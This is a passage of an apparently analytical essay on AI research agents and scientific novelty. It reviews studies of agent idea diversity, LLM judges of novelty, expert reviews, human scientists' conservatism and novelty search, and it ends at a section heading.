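Audran-Reiss and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with the model DeepSeek-R1 on 22 competitions, prompting some agents for varied ideas and others for similar ones. Agents prompted for similar ideas used no more than two approaches in their first five ideas in 70 per cent of competitions, compared with 40 per cent for agents prompted for varied ideas. They also won medals less often, at a rate of 38.6 per cent compared with 45.5 per cent under one search procedure, and 38.6 per cent compared with 47.0 per cent under another.

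About half of that loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a model called T5, and their runs timed out repeatedly. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having alternatives when an agent couldn't implement an idea, which should matter less as agents become better programmers.

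The two groups also differed in more than variety, because only the varied group's prompts asked for a simple first idea and more complex later ones. The researchers reduced the variety of an agent that already had some, so their result doesn't show that adding more would help. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, had no effect on the medal rate.

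Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, found no benefit from trying more varied approaches. They ran six agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine learning research tasks and grouped each agent's programs into families of similar code. The number of families per attempt had almost no correlation with the final result (0.012). Agents did slightly better when they moved far from the starting program (0.115) and concentrated on a few directions. An earlier version of the paper (2025) had found that, among agents using the same language model, the more exploratory ones tended to do better. The later correlations combine tasks with very different room for improvement, which could hide a relationship within individual tasks.

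The benefit may depend on the task. One of the six agents, which kept any change that raised its score, ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped but sixth on tasks where they seldom did. Zou and colleagues built another agent that works the same way until progress stalls, then explores several branches. It had the best average, 0.208 compared with 0.193 for the next best. Its behavior is somewhat like that of Kuhn's scientists, who take alternatives seriously only after normal science has run into trouble.

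A novel method may still perform poorly. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that GPT-5's solutions to machine learning competitions were more novel than those of human medal winners, but only 21.25 per cent of its runs reached medal level. Human gold medallists had more novel solutions than bronze medallists. That comparison excludes people who tried something unusual and won nothing, so it probably makes novel human solutions look more successful than they are.

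### A good method or a familiar one?

Agents that all choose the same method may be right to do so. An inverted index, for example, is a familiar way to search text and also a very good one. Neither the economics study nor the categories in *Beyond Final Scores* can show whether agents chose a method for its quality or out of habit, because a count of methods doesn't reveal why they were chosen.

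In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents could use any algorithm to train a language model further. They overwhelmingly chose supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Some wrote as many as ten versions of their training script without trying another kind of training. Most stopped well before the time limit, so they had time to test an alternative, though it might have performed worse.

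In *Athanor* (2026), four agents had 447 datasets available for training a model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same one as their main source, and it made up 76 to 87 per cent of the public data in their first mixtures. Together they looked at only 43 of the datasets, and none of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. They relied on the dataset's reputation, which it may have deserved, rather than on a test of their own.

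Experiments that change the agents' choices provide stronger evidence. In Wen and colleagues' study, the directed team found better methods than the undirected team, so the undirected agents had not converged on the best available approach. The experiment by Audran-Reiss and colleagues shows that agents can perform worse when their ideas are similar, but much of the drop came from agents failing to get a particular model to run. Neither experiment shows that the agents converged on methods because they were familiar.

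Agents can also get stuck because of their own early results. Li and colleagues stopped runs about halfway and had each agent continue with or without its memory, starting from the same program. Memory improved the next version on average for six of the seven models. But in one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger algorithm once, found it slow and given up on it. The agent that remembered this stayed with a weaker algorithm, while the one without the memory tried the stronger algorithm again, got it working and overtook the first.

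*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that an agent became averse to risk after failures, though it studied only one run. It suggests requiring the agent to try a new mechanism at regular intervals, even if the agent thinks it is unlikely to succeed. Li and colleagues tested a milder approach, reminding the agent after every five saved versions to consider a larger change if progress had stalled. After one reminder, an agent stopped refining its Python code and rewrote the program in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The reminder was part of a set of changes that also helped on other software tasks but brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

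## How can novelty be judged when the judge shares the generator's training data?

Many laboratories that generate thousands of research ideas use a second language model to choose among them cheaply. This judge was trained on much the same literature as the model that wrote the ideas. It may rate an old idea as new because the paper that first proposed it was obscure and left little trace in either model. It may also reject an idea as unsound because nothing in the literature resembles it. The second error is worse, because it removes the ideas most likely to challenge an existing framework, while the first wastes some computing on retesting a forgotten idea.

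### How a judge filters out unorthodox ideas

Suppose a model proposes 100 ideas, 5 of which lie outside the field's framework, and that a judge passes 60 per cent of the conventional ideas but only 30 per cent of the unorthodox ones. On average, 57 conventional ideas and 1.5 unorthodox ones survive, so the unorthodox share falls from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

Adding two judges changes nothing if they share the first one's errors, because all three pass and reject the same ideas. If their errors are independent, the outcome depends on the voting rule. When one pass is enough, an unorthodox idea fails only if all three judges reject it, which has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so about 3.3 of the 5 survive. But the same rule passes 89 of the 95 conventional ideas, including many weak ones, so the laboratory has to test about 92 ideas instead of 58 or 59. A majority vote passes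 only 1.1 of the unorthodox ideas, fewer than a single judge would.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do this more. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and models may share fewer errors when they judge research. Still, a panel of the best available models probably provides fewer independent opinions than it has members.

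### Expert ratings before and after the work

Human experts are the usual alternative. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 natural language processing researchers write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each of the same topics, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style so that the prose wouldn't reveal its source, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews.

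The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. When one of the researchers picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand, those ideas averaged 5.81. Reviewers rated the agent's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The people who wrote ideas probably didn't submit their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The study also limited everyone to new ways of prompting language models, which left little room for a new research question and none for a new framework. Si and colleagues also split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group placed in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.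 On the same measure, reviewers of language model papers at a large 2024 conference agreed 71.9 per cent of the time.

A reviewer who has only a proposal has to imagine the results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 24 of the agent's ideas and 19 of the experts' ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

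The agent's ideas fell in average novelty score from 5.78 to 4.73, while the experts' ideas stayed at about 4.9. The agent's average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, and the experts' only from 4.83 to 4.78. The agent's ideas lost their advantage and finished behind on average. With one score per idea, however, the final differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the agent's ideas were worse.

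The drop in novelty scores is odd, since carrying out an idea doesn't change whether somebody had it before. In the first study, novelty scores correlated with excitement scores (0.72), so part of the original novelty rating was probably enthusiasm for a method that reviewers assumed would work. Once reviewers had real results, they noticed weak performance and missing comparisons with earlier methods. Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the drop. For example, six of the agent's ideas lost a planned evaluation by people, but excluding those six didn't change the result.

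Carrying out an idea is therefore a much better test than rating a proposal, but it is biased against unfamiliar approaches. A hundred hours is enough to try a new prompt but seldom enough to make an unfamiliar approach competitive with one that researchers have refined for years.

### Old ideas in new words

Reviewers can also miss that an idea already exists. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written documents and told them to assume copying and look for the source. The documents were 36 new proposals from the agent built by Si and colleagues, four proposals published with their study, and ten papers by AI Scientist, an early system that automates the whole research process.

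The experts found that 18 of the 50 documents (36 per cent) either matched an earlier method step by step or took much of their method from two or three earlier papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24 per cent of the 50 documents), and many authors in the remaining cases could not be reached. One proposal used a "resonance graph" in the same way that a published paper had used a weighted adjacency matrix, and its other steps also matched the paper's. The reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match.

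People told to find copying tend to find it, and authors may be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's, although those authors did lower the experts' score substantially in four cases. A more serious gap is that all 50 documents came from AI. If 13 experts went looking for unacknowledged reuse in human proposals, they might also find a good deal of it, so the study can't show that models reuse work without acknowledgement more than people do.

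Automatic checks did poorly even on the easier task of detecting copied work. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When a model was given a proposal together with its source, it recognised the match about 89 per cent of the time. But when the models had to search an academic database for the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 68.5 per cent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected no plagiarism in any of the 36 proposals submitted to it.

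From memory alone, GPT-4o identified 32.7 per cent of the sources and Claude only 1.3 per cent. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that GPT-4o did better because it had written the disguised versions. If so, a judge that resembles the generator may be better at identifying the sources of the generator's ideas. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems and found that only 38 per cent reported any method for verifying novelty.

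### Language models prefer questions that experts find obvious

Language models have been poor judges of novelty in most comparisons with experts. The best model Si and colleagues tried matched their reviewers' ranking of ideas 53.3 per cent of the time, and AI Scientist's automatic reviewer did worse than chance. Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), every model had the related papers in its prompt, yet none correctly identified any idea in the lowest category of novelty.

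Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions instead of whole proposals, because a question can be judged without guessing whether it will work. They used a language model to reconstruct the questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. For 50 of the papers, two experts and two LLM judges compared GPT-5.5's best question with the paper's own question and chose the less obvious one.

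| Judge | Chose GPT-5.5's question (per cent) | Chose the authors' question (per cent) | Tie (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Second expert | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52 | 18 | 30 |

Experts agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, but with an LLM judge in only 22 to 40 per cent. The human questions came from well-cited published papers, which makes them a demanding comparison. But GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each question, and the experts still preferred the authors' single attempt.

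Both judges gave GPT-5.5's questions higher novelty scores than their own model's questions, so self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing, doesn't explain this result. The judges might still have a smaller bias of this kind, or all these models might favour the same kind of question. If the models share a preference, a laboratory can't solve the problem by using a different company's model as the judge.

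The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one earlier paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the LLM judges rate the questions on these faults, and both judges now favoured the authors' questions, in 82 and 90 per cent of cases. So the judges could detect narrowness but didn't count it against novelty, and may even have rewarded it. When a new prompt led Gemini to write broader questions, its originality rating of its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3.

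Embedding distance would not have exposed the problem either. The authors' questions were closer in meaning to the earlier papers than the models' were, perhaps because the reconstruction started from gaps in those papers. A question can use a paper's vocabulary and still address a much larger subject.

### Comparing ideas with what researchers did next

Another approach is to hide the recent literature, have a model propose ideas, and check whether researchers later pursued them. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had the model Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas on ten machine learning topics. It wrote half of them after searching papers published before June 2023 and half without any search. Each idea was then compared with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Every later paper that was similar enough received an impact score:

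impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

The citation term ranges from 0 for the least cited paper to 1 for the most cited, and the venue term is 1 for a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if nothing matches.

Of the ideas written after a search, 81 per cent matched a later paper, compared with 42 per cent of those written without one. Their average HindSight scores were 0.297 and 0.119. An LLM judge rated the two groups almost the same overall but considered the ideas written without a search more novel. Among the ideas written after a search, those rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that the judge overvalues ideas that merely sound novel.

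However, an accurate judge could produce the same correlation. HindSight credits an idea only if it resembles work that other people later published, and an original idea is less likely to do so. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The examples partly support Jiang's reading, since many of the ideas that the judge liked but nobody published were vague plans for a "holistic" or "unified" framework.

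The scores also measure impact rather loosely. The median for ideas written after a search was 0.403, so a typical idea got almost all its score from matching some paper at a leading conference rather than from citations. Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period the model was supposed to anticipate. Jiang's main example of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method with 1,397 citations, but that method came out in August 2023, so the training data may have included it.

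In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written proposals with the work of whole research communities. Agents using six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. A language model summarised each proposal, and each paper published in 2026, in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model checked which parts matched, and rarer matches counted for more. In machine learning systems, for example, 43 per cent of the 2026 papers had the same motivation as another 2026 paper but only 4 per cent had the same approach, so a matching approach counted nearly four times as much as a matching motivation.

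Zhong and colleagues used the rate at which human papers match one another as the standard, because even those papers don't match very often. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that rate for the literature they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas. The agents found the community's problems and motivations much more often than its approaches. In one case, a human paper and an agent's proposal both addressed the delay when a large model has to fetch parts of itself from slower memory. The researchers retrained the model to reuse recently fetched parts, while the agent left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need.

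A proposal that nobody published might be a poor idea or a neglected opportunity. To find out which is more common, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. The reviewers rated each document's expected success from 0 to 100. Proposals that matched a human paper scored 54, while the papers they matched scored 69. Unmatched proposals scored 47, while unmatched papers scored 72. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked ones.

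That conclusion seems likely for most of them, but the test could easily miss an exception. A reviewer would mark down an unfamiliar-looking approach on expected success in particular. The unmatched proposals were only about a point behind the matched ones on overall rating. The reviewers also labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39 per cent of the papers, so they could often guess which they were reading. And the human projects had already survived long enough to become papers, while nobody had tried the proposals. Matching human work doesn't guarantee quality either, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model but received the lowest ratings.

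Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, studied a smaller decision, the choice between two possible next steps for a recent machine learning project. They gave eight models the project's goal and results, along with one next step from the project's authors and one from a similar paper. In one pair, for an agent that searches biomedical papers, the project's authors wanted to add tools such as following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

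Depending on the model, the eight models chose the original researchers' direction in both presentation orders for 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of the 80 pairs, and the alternative in both orders for 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. Random choice would give 25 per cent for each. For 24 pairs, at least four models chose the alternative in both orders. Most of these preferences persisted when the prompt was changed, even when it asked which direction the original researchers would choose.

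The models' choices stay within the norms of their field even when they differ from the authors'. Both options came from ordinary papers, and one of the clearer patterns was a shift towards scaling up a result or extending it to more cases, which is normal science. The authors' choice was also not necessarily right. In a small pilot, other people chose the same direction only 61.1 per cent of the time, so Trehan and Chopra treat the authors' choice as a point of comparison and not as the correct answer.

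### High scores for a narrow set

Rating ideas one at a time also fails to show when they repeat each other. Suppose 50 copies of a model each submit a slightly different version of one good idea, and every version scores 8 out of 10. Another group submits 50 different ideas that average 7. A laboratory that compares the averages will choose the first group and get only one idea, even though each review was accurate.

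Reviewers rarely see enough ideas to notice the repetition. Each reviewer in the first study by Si and colleagues read between two and seven ideas, after the agent had discarded its near-duplicates. Detecting that a set of ideas lacks variety requires comparing them with one another.

IdeaTaste measures the diversity of proposals by checking how many of a proposal's parts also appear in its closest neighbours. Human papers scored 84 to 88 per cent. When agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were given only the general area, they scored 13 to 19 per cent. Giving them separate topics and access to one another's earlier proposals raised the figure to between 52 and 63 per cent. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger didn't bring it much closer to human research, and the rate of matching levelled off well below the human standard. But like the embedding measures of breadth, the diversity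 score can't show whether varied proposals share an assumption.

Human reviewers have some of the same problems as LLM judges. They read the same journals, see a few ideas at a time, and may be biased against novel proposals. But no two have had the same education or read exactly the same papers. In the example of the 100 ideas, disagreement between reviewers, which editors usually regard as a nuisance, allows an unorthodox idea to survive, provided that one favourable opinion is enough. A laboratory could therefore set aside part of its budget for ideas that divide the reviewers, though none of these studies tested whether that would lead to better research.

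### A yardstick for each rung

The best way to judge an idea depends on how much it would change. The table follows the ladder of novelty.

| Rung | Most useful yardstick | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuning a setting | A measured result on a fixed test | Gains that come from exploiting the test |
| 2. Recombining known methods | A measured result, plus an expert search for earlier versions | A source that nobody remembers |
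| 3. A new method | Expert review after somebody has carried the idea out | A method that needs years of refinement |
| 4. A new research question | Comparison by several experts, then a check on whether others took up the question | A good question that nobody pursued |
| 5. A new framework | Its record over decades in explaining anomalies and supporting further research | Nearly everything at the time of the proposal |

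A measured result works well for judging smaller advances because everyone accepts the test, but a new framework may change which tests matter. Kuhn pointed out that the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and that Lavoisier's chemistry gave up this explanation. A panel of chemists who considered that explanation essential would have had a reasonable objection to Lavoisier's theory.

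New frameworks also tend to perform poorly at first. When Copernicus published his Sun-centred astronomy in 1543, it predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the old Earth-centred system. Kepler's much more accurate tables appeared 84 years later. A test like HindSight, with its 30-month window, would have given Copernicus a score close to zero because few astronomers were working on anything similar.

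## Are human scientists less conservative?

Most working scientists never propose a new framework, so we learn little from the fact that a model seldom does unless we compare it with people. Large studies of publications, grant reviews and careers provide part of that comparison. They suggest that individual scientists are mostly cautious and that fields often get new ideas from people who enter from outside.

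### Most research repeats known links

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured caution in biomedical chemistry. They took 6.5 million abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had tagged with at least two chemicals, and treated two chemicals as linked once they had appeared in the same article. Of the links in articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent repeated a link from an earlier article, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical new to the literature.

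These shares hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, although the number of untried pairs for every known one grew from 22 to 188. Most untried pairs are surely not worth trying, but Foster and colleagues still think scientists were passing up good ones.

Caution also made sense for a scientist's career. Articles with only repeat links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a jump. If 80 per cent of repeat projects lead to a publication, the expected return is 6.7 citations per project. To match that, projects on new links would have to be published 61 per cent of the time, and jumps 52 per cent. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, though they couldn't observe the failures. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes took more risks than other scientists, so the hope of exceptional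 recognition may explain why any scientists take these risks.

The 14.2 per cent of links that were new is not directly comparable with the 10.5 per cent of AI ideas in which Tang and Yang found a new research question. A pair of chemicals is a much smaller thing than a research question, and some pairs appeared together only incidentally. Nearly all the work on these chemicals, risky or not, was also normal science.

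### Reviewers like a little novelty

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and others describe an experiment they ran inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by pairing up the standard medical keywords that described it and calculating what share of the pairs had never appeared together in the literature.

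The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, length and the applicant's record. That figure comes from a straight-line fit, but scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, by about a point between the least and most close, so favouritism towards their own specialities doesn't explain the result.

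Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers misjudge ideas from outside the paradigm by interpreting them with knowledge that no longer applies. But the researchers could randomly assign only the reviewers, not the novelty of the proposals, and they accept that very novel proposals may be worse on average. If reviewers do have this bias, it differs from that of the LLM judges, which had trouble recognising novelty. Human reviewers may recognise novelty but doubt that it will lead to good results.

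Novel work also has a slow start after publication. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied research articles from 2001 in every discipline. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave each new pair more weight the less the two journals had in common:

novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals)

The sum covers the new pairs of journals in a paper's references. Two journals are similar if other papers cite each of them alongside the same third journals. One example is the discovery that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. The paper reporting it cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The discovery led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

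In a 2016 summary of the work, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan report that only 11 per cent of papers made any new pair. Papers in the top 1 per cent of their field for novelty had 40 per cent higher odds of becoming one of its 1 per cent most cited over 14 years. That would raise an ordinary 1 per cent chance to about 1.4 per cent, so the great majority still didn't become hits. In the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They appeared in journals whose impact factor (average citations per article) was 18 per cent lower, and their extra success came from readers in other fields.

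This measure gives high scores to recombination, the second rung of the ladder of novelty. A paper that challenged its field's basic assumptions while citing the usual journals would score zero. Language models might score well, since Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that they often propose connecting separate literatures.

### How newcomers change a field

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used similarity of text and keywords to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared changes in publication there with changes in 31,142 matched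 subfields of comparable scientists who had lived.

After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the matched subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The rise was about 38 per cent for papers that became among the 1 per cent most cited, while the number of little-cited papers did not grow. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream topics but drew on outside literature and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

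The stars had seldom blocked these outsiders directly. In the last five years of their lives, only three had sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health and only three had edited journals. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost the most accomplished scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure.

The evidence still only partly supports Planck's remark. The newcomers changed the direction of their subfields without overturning what people there believed, and Azoulay and colleagues describe the result as many small revolutions. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept paradigm-shifting ideas more slowly than novices do. The life sciences consist of many small subfields, so succession may work differently in mathematics or particle physics.

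*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, May 2026) is a study of age and creativity in 12.5 million scientists. The researchers separated two kinds of creativity, which Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (University of Chicago). They called a paper novel if it drew on previously unconnected areas, and disruptive if later papers cited it without citing its references, which suggests that it had replaced the older work. Scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive as the years since their first publication went by.

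The average age of the papers a scientist cites also rises by about one month for each year of their career. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first publication. Cui, Lin and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions and found that older reviewers pushed authors towards older references. An earlier version of the research, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found less turnover of topics in fields with more older scientists. It also found that researchers who changed institution, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work.

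The measure of disruption is the weak point in this evidence, because a paper can score highly without overturning a framework if it describes a convenient tool that people cite without mentioning its predecessors. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure, and *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues for reconsidering earlier findings that rest on it, including those on age. The evidence on the ageing of references doesn't depend on that measure and is easier to trust.

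If the pattern holds, language models look more like older scientists than young ones, because they often connect literatures and seldom propose to replace anything. This is only an analogy, because one set of studies counted citations and the other classified ideas. Lingfei Wu, one of the study's senior researchers, attributes the tendency in older scientists to how much they know, which would also fit a model trained on much of the literature.

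### Scientists who use AI tools

AI could also narrow science while people are still choosing the topics. The study of 41 million papers that Djajadikerta cites as a warning is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later published. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the use of AI from the titles and abstracts of papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

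Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of that difference probably reflects which scientists take up AI. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar citation records in their first three years, those who began using AI in the third year had only 24 per cent more annual citations by the tenth, and about 10 per cent more papers.

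To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding and drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field. They measured the distance from each batch's average position to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers, which were also more concentrated on particular problems. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues interpret this as crowding around popular topics, with little exchange between the people working on them.

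Most of these tools were not language models. They included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that analyse images, neither of which can suggest a research project. The results for papers since 2023 show the same pattern, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. The study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower.

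Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to scientists applying AI to problems with plenty of data. Topics whose abstracts mentioned data more often tended to have a larger share of papers using AI, and this correlation grew from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.43 since 2023. If data availability is the main cause, the narrowing has little to do with inherited assumptions. The narrowing did persist when they compared topics with similar amounts of data, but they estimated those amounts by counting words such as "dataset", which is a crude measure.

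A tool that supplies missing data may have the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one.

### One cautious scientist and a thousand copies

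A scientific community can question its assumptions even if hardly any of its members do. Suppose 10 of a field's 1,000 scientists are inclined to doubt its main assumption and the other 990 never think about it. The typical scientist is completely conservative on this point, but some of the ten may spend a career on their doubts. A thousand copies of a model all start from the same probabilities. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of raising the doubt, some almost certainly will, though the doubt may not outlast the session. If the chance is one in a million, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that any of the thousand copies will raise it.

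Human dissent is less independent than this example suggests. Scientists in a field learn from the same textbooks, and the outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study stayed away from some subfields until the leading figure died. A model has no reputation to lose by contradicting a famous scientist, though it may have learned deference from its training data.

Models are also much easier to change. A user can tell one to reject an assumption, and a developer can retrain or replace it within months, while an eminent scientist may shape a subfield for decades. But a new model trained on much the same literature is less of a newcomer than a physicist who moves into biology. A newer model's output isn't always more varied either, as the fitness experiment by Deng and colleagues showed. Replacing a model also changes every copy at once, so they all share any new blind spot.

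Most studies of AI ideas compare one model with papers by many people, which tests whether the model's ideas are less varied than a community's. To find out whether the model is more conservative than a typical scientist, researchers would have to give individual scientists and separate sessions of the model the same papers, instructions and time, and collect many proposals from each. Experts would then count the proposals that drop one of the field's main assumptions.

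Suppose 100 scientists write 20 proposals each. Four of them each challenge one assumption in 10 of their proposals, and no two challenge the same one. The other 96 never challenge an assumption, so 40 of the 2,000 proposals do. A model also writes 2,000 proposals, and 20 of them challenge an assumption, always the same one. The model is less conservative than the typical scientist, but the scientists as a group produce twice as many challenges and question four assumptions instead of one.

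If the typical scientist scores zero on such a test, no model can score lower, so the test can't show that a model is more conservative. A more revealing test would give scientists and models the same experiment, with a real but unexpected effect hidden in the results, and record who investigates the effect and who adjusts the analysis to remove it. A model that removed the effect more often than the median scientist, with the same tools and deadline, would be more conservative in the sense that matters most to Kuhn's account.

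## Can a model's sense of what is interesting lead it to new ideas?

A learned sense of what people find interesting can steer a search past a lot of trivial work and towards some new ideas. It is much less reliable for ideas whose value becomes clear only after people have used them, as often happens with new frameworks. Researchers turned to this kind of guide because a fixed goal, though more obvious, can lead a search into a dead end.

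### Why search without a goal?

A search with a fixed goal normally keeps the candidates that come closest to that goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that this often fails for ambitious goals, because the stepping stones to a great result seldom resemble it. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

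Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards any behaviour that differs from earlier ones. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. With k = 3, a behaviour at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from its neighbours scores 3. A behaviour in a crowded region, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, scores 0.2.

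Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary program repeatedly copied and altered the small neural networks that steered the robots, favouring networks whose robots scored highly. The goal-based version scored a robot by how close it finished to a target, so robots that got stuck in dead ends near the target scored well. Novelty search scored a robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished, and a third version assigned scores at random.

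| Maze | Novelty search (runs solved) | Goal-based search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, where it needed 18,274 attempts on average and goal-based search needed 56,334.

The mazes were designed to be deceptive, so the results show that ignoring the goal can help, not that it usually does. Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counts as a different behaviour. They compared the robots' finishing positions, which suits a task about reaching a place. When they compared robots only by their distance from the target, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

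The last row of the table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two of the maze's walls gone, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. A research agent has far more ways to do something new without learning anything useful. For example, it could run a new experiment each time by training a classifier on images sorted by file name, then file size, then the photographer's birthday.

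### A language model as the filter

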